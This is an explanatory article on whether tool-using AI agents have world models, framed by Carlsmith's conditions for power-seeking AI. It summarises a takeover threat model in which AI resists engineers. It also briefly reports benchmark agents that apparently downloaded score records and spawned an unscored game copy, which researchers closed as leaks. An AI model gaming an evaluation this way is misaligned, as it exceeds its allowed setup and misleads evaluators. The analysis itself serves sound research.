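# Do AI agents that use outside simulators, search and code have world models?

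## What does it mean for an AI agent to plan with a model of the world?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions one after another and observing what each of them does. Most agents today are built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Some agents plan, which roughly means that they predict what each of several actions would lead to and use those predictions to choose one. The neural network can make the predictions itself, or the agent can write a program to compute them, run a simulator that somebody else built, or search for the answer. This matters to the study of AI risk because Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, limited his well-known definition of dangerous AI to systems that plan with models of the world.

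### A program that tries the move first

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation published in March 2026 to test AI agents. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours, which changes only when the player acts (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player can press one of a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on these games. The agent was a language model that runs in a loop and can read files, write files and execute code. In one game, m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze-like level. The researchers did not instruct the agent to model the game, but it wrote functions that take the positions of the two blocks and a move, and return the positions that would follow. When later levels introduced switches, the agent added a variable for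 them. It then ran a breadth-first search using its own program, trying every possible first move, then every move that could follow each of those, and so on until a sequence reached the goal. The agent found valid routes of more than 50 moves this way.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the language model, this agent scored 100% in all five runs at m0r0. A version without the researchers' log of past moves averaged 34.2%. The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, and a level that takes the agent twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of full marks. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra worked in much the same way when it could run code. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote maze_solver.py to get around a maze-like game, combat_solver.py to deal with the guards and patrol_solver.py for the moving patrols, and it used another script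 to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

In m0r0, GPT-5.5 wrote a program, and a Python interpreter, which is ordinary software, ran it to predict where the blocks would end up more than 50 moves ahead. The interpreter computed that prediction rather than the neural network. One could fairly say that GPT-5.5 had a model of the maze because every rule in the program came from it, or that it had none because it never traced the route itself.

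### Network, scaffold and tools

The network in an AI agent is the trained neural network, usually a large language model. On its own, it only takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. The scaffold is the software around the network, which researchers and companies often call a harness.

The scaffold and the network work in a loop. The scaffold sends the network a text containing the instructions, the current state of the game and recent events. The network returns more text, which may include a tool call, a request in an agreed format for other software to do something and return the result. The scaffold runs the requested program, adds the output to the text, and sends everything back to the network. In m0r0, "run this search" was a tool call, and so was each request to write a file.

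Zhu and Cai (2026) write in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a scaffold sets, at a minimum, the instructions, the available actions, the form in which observations reach the network, and the point at which the agent stops. Scaffolds in real use add memory stores, spending limits, approval steps, monitoring and procedures for recovering from errors. Memory matters a good deal. The agents that Fox and colleagues built could take in up to about 250,000 tokens (fragments of words) at a time, while the log of a single game could run past 320,000 lines. At any moment, most of the agent's record was therefore outside the network, and the agent had to fetch it with a tool call.

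The composite system is the network, the scaffold and the tools, considered together as a single agent. The target environment is where that system's actions count. For m0r0, this is the real game, where a wasted move lowers the score, and not the agent's program, where the agent can try a thousand moves without affecting the score.

### World models and the transition function

A world model, in the broad sense that suits agents with tools, is anything that takes a state and a possible action and yields a prediction of what would follow. Researchers write this as a transition function:

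P(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the current state, a is an action and s′ is a possible next state. The expression is the probability that the next state is s′, given that the state is s and the agent does a. In m0r0, s is the position of the two blocks and a might be "left". Since the game involves no chance, the function gives one next position a probability of 1 and every other position 0. In a setting such as a business negotiation, the probability would be spread over many outcomes. The agent also would not see the full state, so it would first have to estimate s from what it can observe.

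The environment has a true transition function, which a world model only approximates. A simulator is a program that works as a world model by computing the next state step by step. Repeatedly feeding each predicted state back in with another action produces a sequence of predicted states called a rollout. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, calls the kind of program the m0r0 agent wrote an executable world model, defined as a hypothesis about the task environment that the agent writes as runnable code and maintains over time.

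Researchers differ on whether a world model must be internal to the agent. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats it as internal and traces the idea to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that organisms carry "working models" of the world in their minds. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) uses "simulator" and "world model" interchangeably, and studies world models that an agent calls on from outside. The word "internal" is also ambiguous. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) defines a world model as internal, then says that his agent's world model is a Python codebase. That codebase is inside the agent as a whole but outside the network.

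Qian and colleagues give an example of how a planner uses a world model. An agent is trapped in a room with a reinforced metal door and a narrow air vent, and it cannot tell by looking which way out would work.

1. It proposes actions: break the door, or crawl through the vent.
2. It predicts what each would lead to. The simulation shows the door holding, and the vent leading to an exit.
3. It chooses the action with the better predicted outcome, crawls into the vent and gets out.

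When outcomes are uncertain, a common way to write the third step is to give each possible next state s′ a value V(s′) and pick the action a with the largest sum of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) over all next states. The world model supplies only P. The agent also needs values, which come from its objective, and a list of actions to compare, so even a perfect simulator does not plan by itself.

Errors in the world model also add up. If a program predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will predict a whole 50-move route correctly only about 60% of the time. This is why builders have such agents check predictions against the target environment as they go. In Rodionov's design, a program plays the planned moves in the real game, compares each new board with the predicted one and stops at the first difference. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial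 Intuition* (2026) records the first difference but keeps playing the planned moves.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith's report examines the worry that AI systems will seek power over people and that people will permanently lose control of them. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and at more than 10% a year later. The argument concerns systems that meet three conditions:

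- Advanced capability: they "outperform the best humans on some set of tasks", namely tasks which "when performed at advanced levels grant significant power in today's world". His examples include scientific research, hacking and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives", and do so "on the basis of models of the world".
- Strategic awareness: the models they plan with "represent with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining power", by which he means power over "humans and the real-world environment".

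An AI system can plan without strategic awareness. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as an agentic planner, but its models cover only the game, so it has no strategic awareness.

Carlsmith focuses on AI systems that plan because he thinks people could usually contain the harm done by systems that don't, though he agrees that a very capable one could do terrible harm. He imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. This is bad for the other town, but the system does nothing to stop the engineers from fixing it. The dangerous case is a system that resists the engineers, or takes over more computers, because doing so would help it reach its objective.

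Carlsmith expects power-seeking because power is useful for almost any objective. But that usefulness affects a system's behaviour only if the system works out what having more power would lead to and acts on the answer. He presents the link between planning and power-seeking as an empirical claim, and allows that training might produce planners that never consider seeking power. He also says that his notion of planning is one of the parts of his argument most likely to mislead.

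Two of the three conditions, planning and awareness, concern the same models. If the composite system's world model does not count as the system's own, the system fails both conditions.

### Who has the world model?

There are three candidates: the network, the scaffold (with its tools), and the composite system.

One reason to attribute the world model to the network is that the network produced everything specific to the game. The controller in Rodionov's experiments sends prompts and restarts levels, and he notes that it contains no logic for solving games. The coding agent wrote the simulator and the planner from scratch, and could presumably write them again if they were deleted. But being able to write a program that makes a prediction is different from being able to make the prediction, just as an engineer who can program a weather simulation cannot work out next week's weather in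 her head.

The argument that the scaffold has the world model is stronger when engineers supply the simulator. For their game and navigation tasks, Qian and colleagues copied the environment in its current state and let the agent try moves in the copy. The networks contributed nothing to that world model. But some agents ran a simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, which weakens the argument, because a simulator can't guide an agent's plans if the agent doesn't use it.

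The remaining option is to credit the composite system, because proposing, predicting and choosing happen in different places and only the whole does all three. People who measure agents already talk this way. ARC Prize describes the results that GPT-6 Astra got with code as the "combined performance of the model and its tools". Zhu and Cai argue that nobody can assign a benchmark score to the network's weights alone when a redesigned interface changes what the same network achieves. The drawback is that the same network can be used in thousands of scaffolds, and each combination might need its own answer.

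The choice has practical consequences. Suppose an evaluator finds that a network without tools loses track of a game after a few moves, and concludes that it does not meet the planning condition. A company then puts the same network in a product that can run code, and the product plans 50 moves ahead. An assessment of the network alone would not cover the product that people will use.

The gap between the two set-ups can be very large. *Schema* (2026) compares the same networks on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in a basic scaffold with no tools and in one designed around writing and testing programs. Across four configurations, scores ranged from 1.2% to 20.2% in the basic scaffold and from 86.1% to 99.2% in the other. The number of games won rose from 0–6 to 22–25. The benchmark's makers regard the public games as an easier demonstration set, but it is hard to attribute such a large difference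 to that.

However, a low score in a basic scaffold can also come from poor memory, so we can't conclude that the tools supplied all of the missing world model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which the standard scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of dropping it, raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% without any simulator. GPT-6 Astra went from 62.7% to 99.9% on a harder, semi-private set of games after a similar change to how the scaffold handled memory. Astra seems not to have needed a separate simulator program for those games, though it still needed the scaffold.

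Elicitation is evaluators' term for using prompts, tools and scaffolds to bring out the most a network can do. Tests with too little elicitation can make a network look safer than the products people will build on it. But evaluators can also err by crediting the network with a world model that a simulator supplies. If an agent can plan only with one particular simulator, cutting off its access to that simulator would stop it from planning, and an assessment that made this error would overlook one of the simplest available safeguards.

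## How do agents get predictions from simulators, code and search?

Different parts of an agent can supply the rules of its environment, compute predictions from them and choose an action. A toy game helps show which part does what. The player starts on cell 0 of a strip of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, and has to reach cell 6. Each move goes one cell left or right, but cell 3 is icy, and a player who enters it slides to cell 4. Nobody tells the agent about the ice.

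The table lists six common arrangements. The last row, a network that learns to predict what code will do, is there for contrast.

| Arrangement | Source of the rules | What computes the prediction | What chooses the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied simulator | Engineers | The simulator | The network |
| Program the agent writes | The network, usually corrected against recorded moves | A Python interpreter | Usually a search program |
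| Classical planner | Usually a human expert | The planner | The planner |
| Network as simulator | The network | The network | A search program in the scaffold |
| Web search | Authors of the pages | Usually the network | The network |
| Trial run in a copy | Builders of the target environment | The copy | The network |
| Network trained on code execution | Training on recorded program runs | The network | The network |

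### A simulator that engineers supply

The simplest arrangement gives the agent a simulator as an optional tool. Qian and colleagues write this as a loop. At step t the real environment is in state Sₜ, and the agent has a trajectory Tₜ, a record of what it has done and observed so far. The agent A reads the trajectory and picks two things:

(cₜ, aₜ) = A(Tₜ), where cₜ is either E or W

Here aₜ is an action and cₜ is the place to apply it. E is the real environment and W is the world model.

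- If the agent picks W, the simulator computes S_pred = W(Sₜ, aₜ). The scaffold adds this predicted state to the trajectory, and the real environment stays in Sₜ.
- If the agent picks E, the action takes effect and the environment moves to Sₜ₊₁ = E(Sₜ, aₜ). The scaffold adds the real outcome to the same trajectory.

The loop ends when the real state meets the goal or the agent runs out of steps. A simulated move uses up a step just as a real one does, so looking ahead leaves fewer steps for real moves. In Qian and colleagues' version of the loop, W always starts from the real current state. An agent on cell 2 of the strip can use W to predict that "right" would take it to cell 4, but from cell 0 it can only predict that "right" leads to cell 1. Simulating several moves in a row would require a W that also accepts predicted states as input.

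The network makes all the choices here, including whether to simulate. The researchers varied the prompt, telling the agent in one mode that W existed and was optional, not mentioning W in another, and instructing the agent to simulate before acting in a third. W did not have to be a copy of the environment. For questions about pictures, it was Wan2.1, a neural network that generates video, which produced an image of what the agent requested. Wan2.1 had learned its rules in training, rather than having them written by people.

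### Programs that the agent writes

An agent can also write its own simulator. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an early agent of this kind, in which the network "does not simulate the world, but instead builds a simulation of the world".

1. The agent makes at least ten moves, mostly at random, and the scaffold records each one: the state, the action, the next state and the reward.
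2. The scaffold shows the network (GPT-4) a random sample of these records and asks for a Python program with two functions, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward.
3. The scaffold runs the program on every record. If a prediction is wrong, it sends the failed cases back to the network and asks for a repair, for up to 50 rounds.
4. A planning routine uses the program to work out which action leads to the most predicted reward, and the agent takes that action. In 5% of moves it acts at random instead.

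Each real move adds a record. If the program gets the new record wrong, the agent goes back to step 2.

After a few rounds of repair, the agent has several flawed programs and must choose which to work on next. For each program, WorldCoder's scaffold keeps a probability distribution over the chance that one more repair will produce a perfect program. The distribution starts as Beta(1 + 5h, 1 + 5(1 − h)), where h is the fraction of records the program reproduces. A program that reproduces 60% of the records starts with an average estimate of about 57%, and one that reproduces 50% starts at 50%. Each failed repair lowers that program's estimate, so after three failures the first program drops to 40%. The scaffold draws a random value from each distribution and sends the program with the highest draw to the network for repair.

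WorldCoder also requires that the program imply some way to reach a reward. Suppose the goal is to open a door with a key, and the agent has never found the key. Many programs fit the records equally well, and this requirement favours one that gives a reward for, say, touching the key. That reward may not exist, but the agent makes progress by trying to get it and corrects the program afterwards. Some rules in such a program are therefore guesses that the agent adopts to have something to aim for.

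In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) had a language model write programs that predict what happens in an environment. The model worked from a description of the environment written by people, which gave it some of the rules, and a fixed set of moves that the researchers had collected in advance, usually from ten playthroughs. For each recorded move, a program earned a third of a point each for correctly predicting the next state, the reward and whether the game ended. A search procedure then prompted the model to write new lines, improve a wrong prediction or fix a crash, and concentrated on the programs that scored best.

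Dainese and colleagues preferred code because it is precise and fast. They measured their programs as four to six orders of magnitude faster than asking a language model to predict each step. This speed lets a planner test thousands of moves, which would usually be impractical if each one required a call to a language model.

### The strip, worked through

In 2026 several groups applied this method to ARC-AGI-3. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to fill in two Python functions. One takes a grid and an action and returns the next grid, and the other takes a grid and returns whether the level is complete. The first function initially returns the grid unchanged, so every rule in it has to come from the agent's work on that game.

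Suppose such an agent has pressed "right" three times on the strip, and the scaffold's log of positions reads 0, 1, 2, 4.

1. The network writes a first program in which "right" adds 1 to the position.
2. The scaffold replays the log through the program. From 0 it predicts 1, and from 1 it predicts 2, both correct. From 2 it predicts 3, but the log has 4. The program fails, and the scaffold returns the failed move to the network.
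3. The network adds a line: a player who enters cell 3 ends up on cell 4. The replay now gives 1, 2, 4, which matches the log.
4. A breadth-first search runs the repaired program from cell 0 and finds the route 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, which takes five moves. The first program would have given six.

The game produced the log, and the network wrote both programs and worked out the repair. The Python interpreter computed every predicted position, the scaffold's replay check caught the mistake, and the search found the route. The first program would have scored 8/9 under Dainese and colleagues' method, since its only error is one of the three next states, but a strict replay check rejects it.

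The repair doesn't affect the rest of this playthrough, because the agent is already on cell 4 and both programs correctly predict that it needs two more moves. The repair would matter if the agent started again from cell 0 or met ice on a later level.

A program can also pass the replay and still be wrong. The log contains no moves to the left, so the check can't distinguish a program in which moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 4 from one in which anyone who enters cell 3 ends up on cell 4. If a player moves left from cell 4, the first program puts them on cell 3 and the second sends them back to cell 4. Skoutnev and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the check as showing consistency with past observations rather than correctness on unseen states. Their scaffold therefore also stops a plan at the first wrong prediction, as Rodionov's does.

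### Who runs the check, and who picks the plan

Agents of this type differ in how much the scaffold enforces. In Skoutnev and colleagues' design, the scaffold blocks all moves to the game while the program gets any logged move wrong. The agent in Rodionov's experiments is prompted to use programs for checking the simulator and executing plans, but it can skip them because it also has direct access to the game.

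Skoutnev and colleagues' scaffold includes a breadth-first search that looks at most 8 moves ahead and examines at most 20,000 states, whereas Rodionov's agent writes its own planner.

An agent's network and tools can also work out the goal together. ARC-AGI-3 hides the goal, so the search has no target even when the program predicts every move correctly. In that case, Skoutnev and colleagues' scaffold searches the program for reachable states that look like progress, such as one where a colour disappears, and ranks them. The network then writes a test for what distinguishes the top candidate, and the search finds the shortest route to it. If the agent gets there and the level does not end, the scaffold permanently rules out that candidate.

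In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a network write simulators of Atari games. They chose the best simulator by testing them on recorded moves that the network had not seen, then used it to preview every available action for a fixed number of frames. In a second call, a network reads the table of previews and picks an action. Not all of the simulator's rules came from play, because the network also received a file with the game's layout and the meaning of its controls.

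The rules can also come from a network's general knowledge instead of recorded moves. In *TESS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a network write one Python function for each type of household action, such as opening or grabbing, based on what it knew about those actions. The prompt included one handwritten function as an example. A second set of functions checks whether an action is possible in a given state. The search that uses these functions can guarantee a correct plan only if the network's knowledge of objects such as fridges and cabinets is correct.

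### A classical planner

Classical planners, which existed long before language models, take a formal description of a problem and search for a sequence of actions that solves it. Given enough time, many will find a plan whenever one exists, and some will find the shortest. Their usual input language is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which splits the description into two files. The domain file defines the possible actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

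*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) connected a network to such a planner. A human expert writes the rules once, in a domain file. When a user describes a problem in English, the network translates it into a problem file, the planner finds a plan, and the network translates the plan back into English. The planner makes all the predictions, by applying the expert's rules to one state after another until it reaches the goal.

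The model can still make mistakes in the translation step. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a puzzle about five blocks. Without an example, it left out that one block was on the table and used a term that was not in the domain file. With one worked example in the prompt, it produced a correct file, and the planner returned a 12-step solution.

The planner's guarantee holds only for the problem as its files describe it. If the expert who writes the domain file for the strip leaves out the ice, the planner will return a six-move route and label it optimal. The same limit applies to the related systems that *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025) surveys, some of which translate a request into logical or numerical constraints and pass these to a solver.

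The network can also write the planner's rules in place of the expert. In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), the network writes both the domain file, which contains these rules, and a Python simulator. The classical planner produces a plan in large steps, and a breadth-first search through the simulator finds the individual moves for each step. The planner does the same work as in Liu and colleagues' system.

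### The network as the simulator

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, had the network make the predictions instead. Their method, RAP, prompts the network to propose actions in the current state, and separately prompts the same network to predict the next state from a state and an action. On the strip, the scaffold would prompt the network to predict where a player who moves right from cell 2 ends up, and the network would answer in text. The answer would be right only if the network had information about the ice, for example from the prompt. RAP does not interact with the real environment while it plans.

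The scaffold organises these answers with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the promising branches. Each round has four phases.

1. Selection: starting from the current state, the search moves down the tree by repeatedly choosing the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + w√(ln N(s) / N(c)). Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward of action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(c) is the number of visits to the state that a leads to, and w sets how much to favour unexplored branches.
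2. Expansion: when the search reaches the edge of the tree, the network proposes several new actions and predicts the state that follows each.
3. Simulation: the network continues from there, action by action, until it reaches an end.
4. Back-propagation: the search uses the rewards along the path to update Q for every action on it.

Suppose the search has visited a state ten times and w is 1. One action has a Q of 0.6 after eight visits, and another has a Q of 0.5 after two. The selection formula gives about 1.14 for the first and 1.57 for the second, so the search tries the less explored action next even though its Q is lower.

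The rewards can come from the network too. RAP can use the probability the network gives to an action, how often repeated samples agree on the next state, or the network's answer to whether a step is correct. It can also use a hand-written rule. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, ordinary code counts how many of the goal conditions a state meets. The code also offers the network only legal moves. The network predicts only what changes, and the code uses that prediction to update the list of facts about the blocks.

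Hao and colleagues motivate RAP by claiming that language models lack an internal world model, yet RAP gets its world model from the same network by changing the prompt. The claim makes more sense as a description of what the network does by default, which is to write one action after another ("pickup red block", then "stack on yellow block") without stating where the blocks are in between. RAP makes it write down those intermediate states and discards paths that turn out badly.

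*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that express their predictions as text, distinguishes RAP from WorldCoder by where the prediction happens. In RAP the network is the world model, while in WorldCoder the network writes code, and the world model is that code together with whatever executes it.

Each approach has an advantage. Tang and colleagues point out that agents reasoning with the network at every step need more calls to it as tasks get longer, while WorldCoder needs at most one call for a new task once it has learned an environment. Hao and colleagues argue, in effect, that planning with code works only in narrow domains, whereas a network can also predict the next step in a word problem or a logical argument. The strip suits code because two lines of Python describe it completely, but the rules of a conversation are much harder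 to write down.

### Web search and retrieval

Web search gives the agent text that somebody has already written, which the scaffold adds to the network's input. Retrieval is a closely related method in which the scaffold searches a fixed collection of documents. Liu and colleagues mention several earlier systems of this kind, including WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers open-ended questions with information from the web.

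If another player has written that cell 3 is slippery, the agent can find that rule by searching, but the network still has to apply it to the agent's position. Li and colleagues count this as one way to build a world model. The scaffold adds retrieved documents to the network's input and prompts it to predict the next state, so the documents change the prediction without further training.

When an agent finds a finished prediction through search, someone else has already computed it. For example, an agent that looks up tomorrow's weather gets the output of a simulator that a weather service ran hours earlier. The agent can't run that simulator to answer new questions, such as what would happen if the agent acted differently.

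A web page can also contain the answer. An agent that reads "press right five times" can solve the strip without predicting anything. Rodionov ran into this problem in an early version of his experiments, when web search was on and the agent could work out which public game it was playing. Some agents tried to look for outside help, and one GPT-5.5 run appears to have downloaded a record of scores or similar material. He discarded the results from that version, switched web search off and removed the game's name from everything the agent could read.

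### Trial runs in a copy

The agent can also try an action in a copy of the target environment and look at the result. A coding agent does this when it runs a modified program in an isolated container, or sandbox, before anyone installs it on a live system. The copy is the same software as the original, so it follows the same rules, and nobody has to discover them or write them down. On the strip, an agent with a second copy of the game would press "right" three times there and see itself land on 4 before starting the real game.

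Qian and colleagues gave their agents copies of this kind. In one of Rodionov's earliest runs, with GPT-5.4, the agent seems to have set one up itself by starting a second instance of the game in which moves didn't count towards the score. It could do this only because the software was running on the researcher's own machine, and ARC-AGI-3's competition mode blocks it. Rodionov treated it as a leak and closed it.

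Researchers can also use copies of an environment to grade an agent. To measure the accuracy of their generated simulators, Dong and colleagues saved the state of the real Atari game, ran every available action from that point, and compared the player's final position with the simulator's preview. The network that chose the actions saw only the previews.

A copy has limits that a written program does not. It has to start in the same state as the original, and it goes out of date if the original changes. It also returns outcomes without explaining them. An agent that sees a move from 2 to 4 still has to guess whether ice, a one-off jump or something else caused it. The agent also has to run the copy again for every other case it cares about.

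### Training the network to predict what code does

A network can also learn to simulate running code itself. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) released a language model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its training data included ordinary code and many recordings of Python programs running and of agents working in software containers. The team reports that the model can simulate the execution of Python code step by step. Li and colleagues describe the model's task as predicting a program's complete output, including any printed text and returned values, from the program and its inputs.

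Meta's CWM, short for Code World Model, is easily confused with the "Code World Models" of Dainese and colleagues. CWM is a network that has learned about Python programs, while Dainese and colleagues use the term for Python programs that a network writes about a game. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2026) point out this difference in *Code World Model*, which presents a third system with the same name. In their system, a coding agent keeps track of a fictional world in code, and a video generator draws it.

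If a network like Meta's received the repaired program for the strip, it could write out 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 without a tool call. A Python interpreter would give the same answer, and would also be right for a program a thousand times longer, where the network might make a mistake. Meta's network learned in training how Python behaves, but it would still have to get the rule about ice on cell 3 from the program. If the program were wrong about the game, even a perfect prediction of its output would be wrong about the game.

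## When does a tool call consult a model, and when is it an action or a look-up?

Most of an agent's tool calls, such as those that read files, add up numbers, save notes or look up facts, don't predict anything about its own actions. If such calls counted as consulting a world model, almost every agent with tools would have one, and Carlsmith's requirement that a system plan "on the basis of models of the world" would exclude very little.

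### Four tests

The four tests below are this reference's own proposal, not an established standard. They turn the definition of a world model into questions about a single tool call.

1. Input: does the call give the tool a state of the target environment and an action that the agent could take there?
2. Output: does the tool return what would follow from that action?
3. Separation: does the action stay out of the target environment?
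4. Use: does the result bear on what the agent chooses?

A call that passes all four tests consults a world model. A call that acts in the target environment is an action, even if the agent made it only to get information. If the call involves no candidate action, it is a look-up or a calculation.

The input and output tests follow Li and colleagues, who call the role of a world model "explicitly counterfactual" because it concerns what would change if the agent took the action. The prediction can be incomplete. For example, a click usually changes only a few elements on a web page that runs to thousands of tokens, so some of the systems they survey predict only the change. The prediction can also be wrong, since a bad simulator is still a world model.

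The use test exists because an agent can run a simulator and then ignore the result. Qian and colleagues report that their agents often discounted the simulator's results and became more confident in a mistaken first guess. An agent can pass the test without acting on the simulator's result, as long as a different result would have led to a different choice. An evaluator could check this by changing the result and seeing whether the agent's next action changes.

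### Applying the tests

The table assumes that the agent takes each result into account, because the use test depends on the agent and not on the tool.

| Tool call | Input | Output | Separation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calculator multiplies two numbers | No | No | Yes | Calculation |
| A physics simulator predicts where a robot's throw would land | Yes | Yes | Yes | World model |
| The agent tries a move in a cloned copy of the environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | World model |
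| A test suite runs on a modified program before anyone installs it | Yes | In part | Yes, if isolated | Partial world model |
| A search returns a general fact | No | No | Yes | Look-up |
| A search returns a forecast of something the agent can't affect | No | No | Yes | Look-up |
| A search returns a forecast of what a particular action would cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | World model for that action only |
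| The agent tries an action for real and then undoes it | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Action |

Using a calculator to work out 17 × 23 doesn't consult a world model, because the calculation contains neither a state nor an action. But a calculator can still help make a prediction. Suppose an agent wants to know how much fuel a van would have left after taking the northern road. The agent's neural network supplies the distance and the fuel used per kilometre, the calculator does the arithmetic, and together they produce the prediction.

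Whether a Python interpreter passes the tests also depends on the call. It passes when it runs the program that the m0r0 agent wrote about its game, but not when it sorts a list. One tool can therefore get different results within a single task. The tests don't settle whether the whole agent has a world model, because an agent that makes only look-ups may still be predicting inside its neural network.

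### Test suites

A test suite is a set of small programs that run a piece of software on chosen inputs and check the results. Coding agents run one after almost every change. Whether running the tests consults a world model depends on where the change is meant to take effect.

Suppose the agent is repairing a shop's payment software, and the target environment is the live system that customers use. The agent changes its own copy of the code and runs the tests in an isolated container, so customers notice nothing. The input is the current software plus a proposed change, and the result shows how the changed software would behave. This tool call consults a model because it tries out the change in a copy.

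A test run gives only a partial prediction, since the tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. A bare "passed" or "failed" leaves out most of the next state and is closer to a judgement of that state than a description of it. A failure message such as "expected 40, got 400" is more informative, because it describes what the software would do if the agent installed it.

If the agent's whole task is instead to make those tests pass, the code in front of it is the target environment. The edit is a real action and running the tests lets the agent observe the effect, so the call is no longer a simulation, even though the software and tests are the same as before. Many coding benchmarks fall somewhere in between, because they grade the agent on hidden tests and the visible tests only roughly predict the grade.

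A test suite can also lack separation from the world. If one of its tests charges a real credit card, the agent has acted on the world while checking its code.

### Forecasts

A search that finds a forecast does not always consult a world model, even though a forecast is a prediction. If an agent is deciding whether to hold an event outdoors, tomorrow's weather forecast will be the same whatever it decides. In the notation P(s′ | s, a), the forecast gives part of the next state s′ but does not depend on the action a.

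This verdict is debatable. For an outdoor event, the weather is nearly all that the agent doesn't know, and the rest of the prediction ("if it rains, the guests get wet") is trivial. The forecast therefore seems to supply the difficult part, but only the network compares holding the event with cancelling it.

Some forecasts name an action. If an agent advising a shop finds an estimate of how much sales would drop after a 10% price rise, that estimate includes a state, an action and an outcome. The search counts as consulting a model for that one action, but the page can't return a prediction for a 5% rise.

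However, the word "if" in a forecast can mislead. An article might report that if shops raise their prices, sales usually drop in the following months. The price rise may drive customers away, or shops may raise prices when they are already in trouble. A planner needs to know what would happen if it raised the price, and it can learn this from the article only if the price rise causes the drop.

### Using the world instead of a model

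An agent can also try something and look at the result instead of predicting it. Rodney Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, defended this approach for the mobile robots he built at MIT and summed it up as "The world is its own best model."

Brooks was reacting to robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s, which sensed their surroundings, built a model of them and then planned a path through the model. These robots were extremely slow, and they spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model rather than on planning. They also depended on the world staying still. One of them, the Stanford Cart, failed when the sun moved, because the shifting shadows confused its estimate of its own position.

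Brooks's robot Allen kept checking its sensors instead. Müller's *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2007) describes its three layers: the first stops the robot from hitting things, the second makes it wander and the third makes it explore distant places. Müller finds a clear sense in which such a system does not represent its environment. According to Brooks, Allen did better than the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation. He adds that Allen's tasks were of a different kind from those of Shakey, the robot best known for planning, so the comparison doesn't extend to Shakey.

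In Brooks's phrase, "model" means mainly a record of how things are now. Sensors can replace such a record, because a robot can look to see where the wall is. But no sensor shows where the robot would be if it turned left. Looking therefore fails the input and output tests, and turning left to find out fails the separation test. Brooks's argument gives a reason to think that agents can often manage without a world model, but it doesn't show that the world itself is one.

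*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as real-world environments for studying agents, partly because experiments there cost less. Coding agents now work in environments like these, and much of what they do fits Brooks's description. To find out what is in a folder, an agent lists the contents, and if it isn't sure of a command, it often runs it and reads the error message. This works well when mistakes do little harm, but badly for something like an email to every customer, where the agent finds out the effect only after sending it.

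An agent that tries things and looks at the results may still have a world model. Its network may choose a command because it predicts that the command will work. Even if an agent acted without any model, and so fell outside Carlsmith's definition, its trials could do damage that a simulation would not.

### Moving a piece in order to think

People also try things in order to think. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied players of Tetris, a video game in which shapes fall one at a time and the player turns and shifts each to fit it among those already at the bottom. *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action*, an earlier paper on the research, used data from more than 30 people playing six games.

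Players turned every type of piece more often than they would need to if they first worked out where it should go and then moved it there. On that approach, a piece with four orientations would need 1.5 turns on average, because it appears in a random orientation and could end up in any of the four. Players also started turning pieces early, occasionally within a tenth of a second, when part of the piece was still off the screen.

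Kirsh and Maglio argue that the extra turns help players think. Turning a piece as it enters reveals its hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting does. Players did this more often when the visible part could have belonged to several shapes in that column, so they seem to have turned the piece to identify it.

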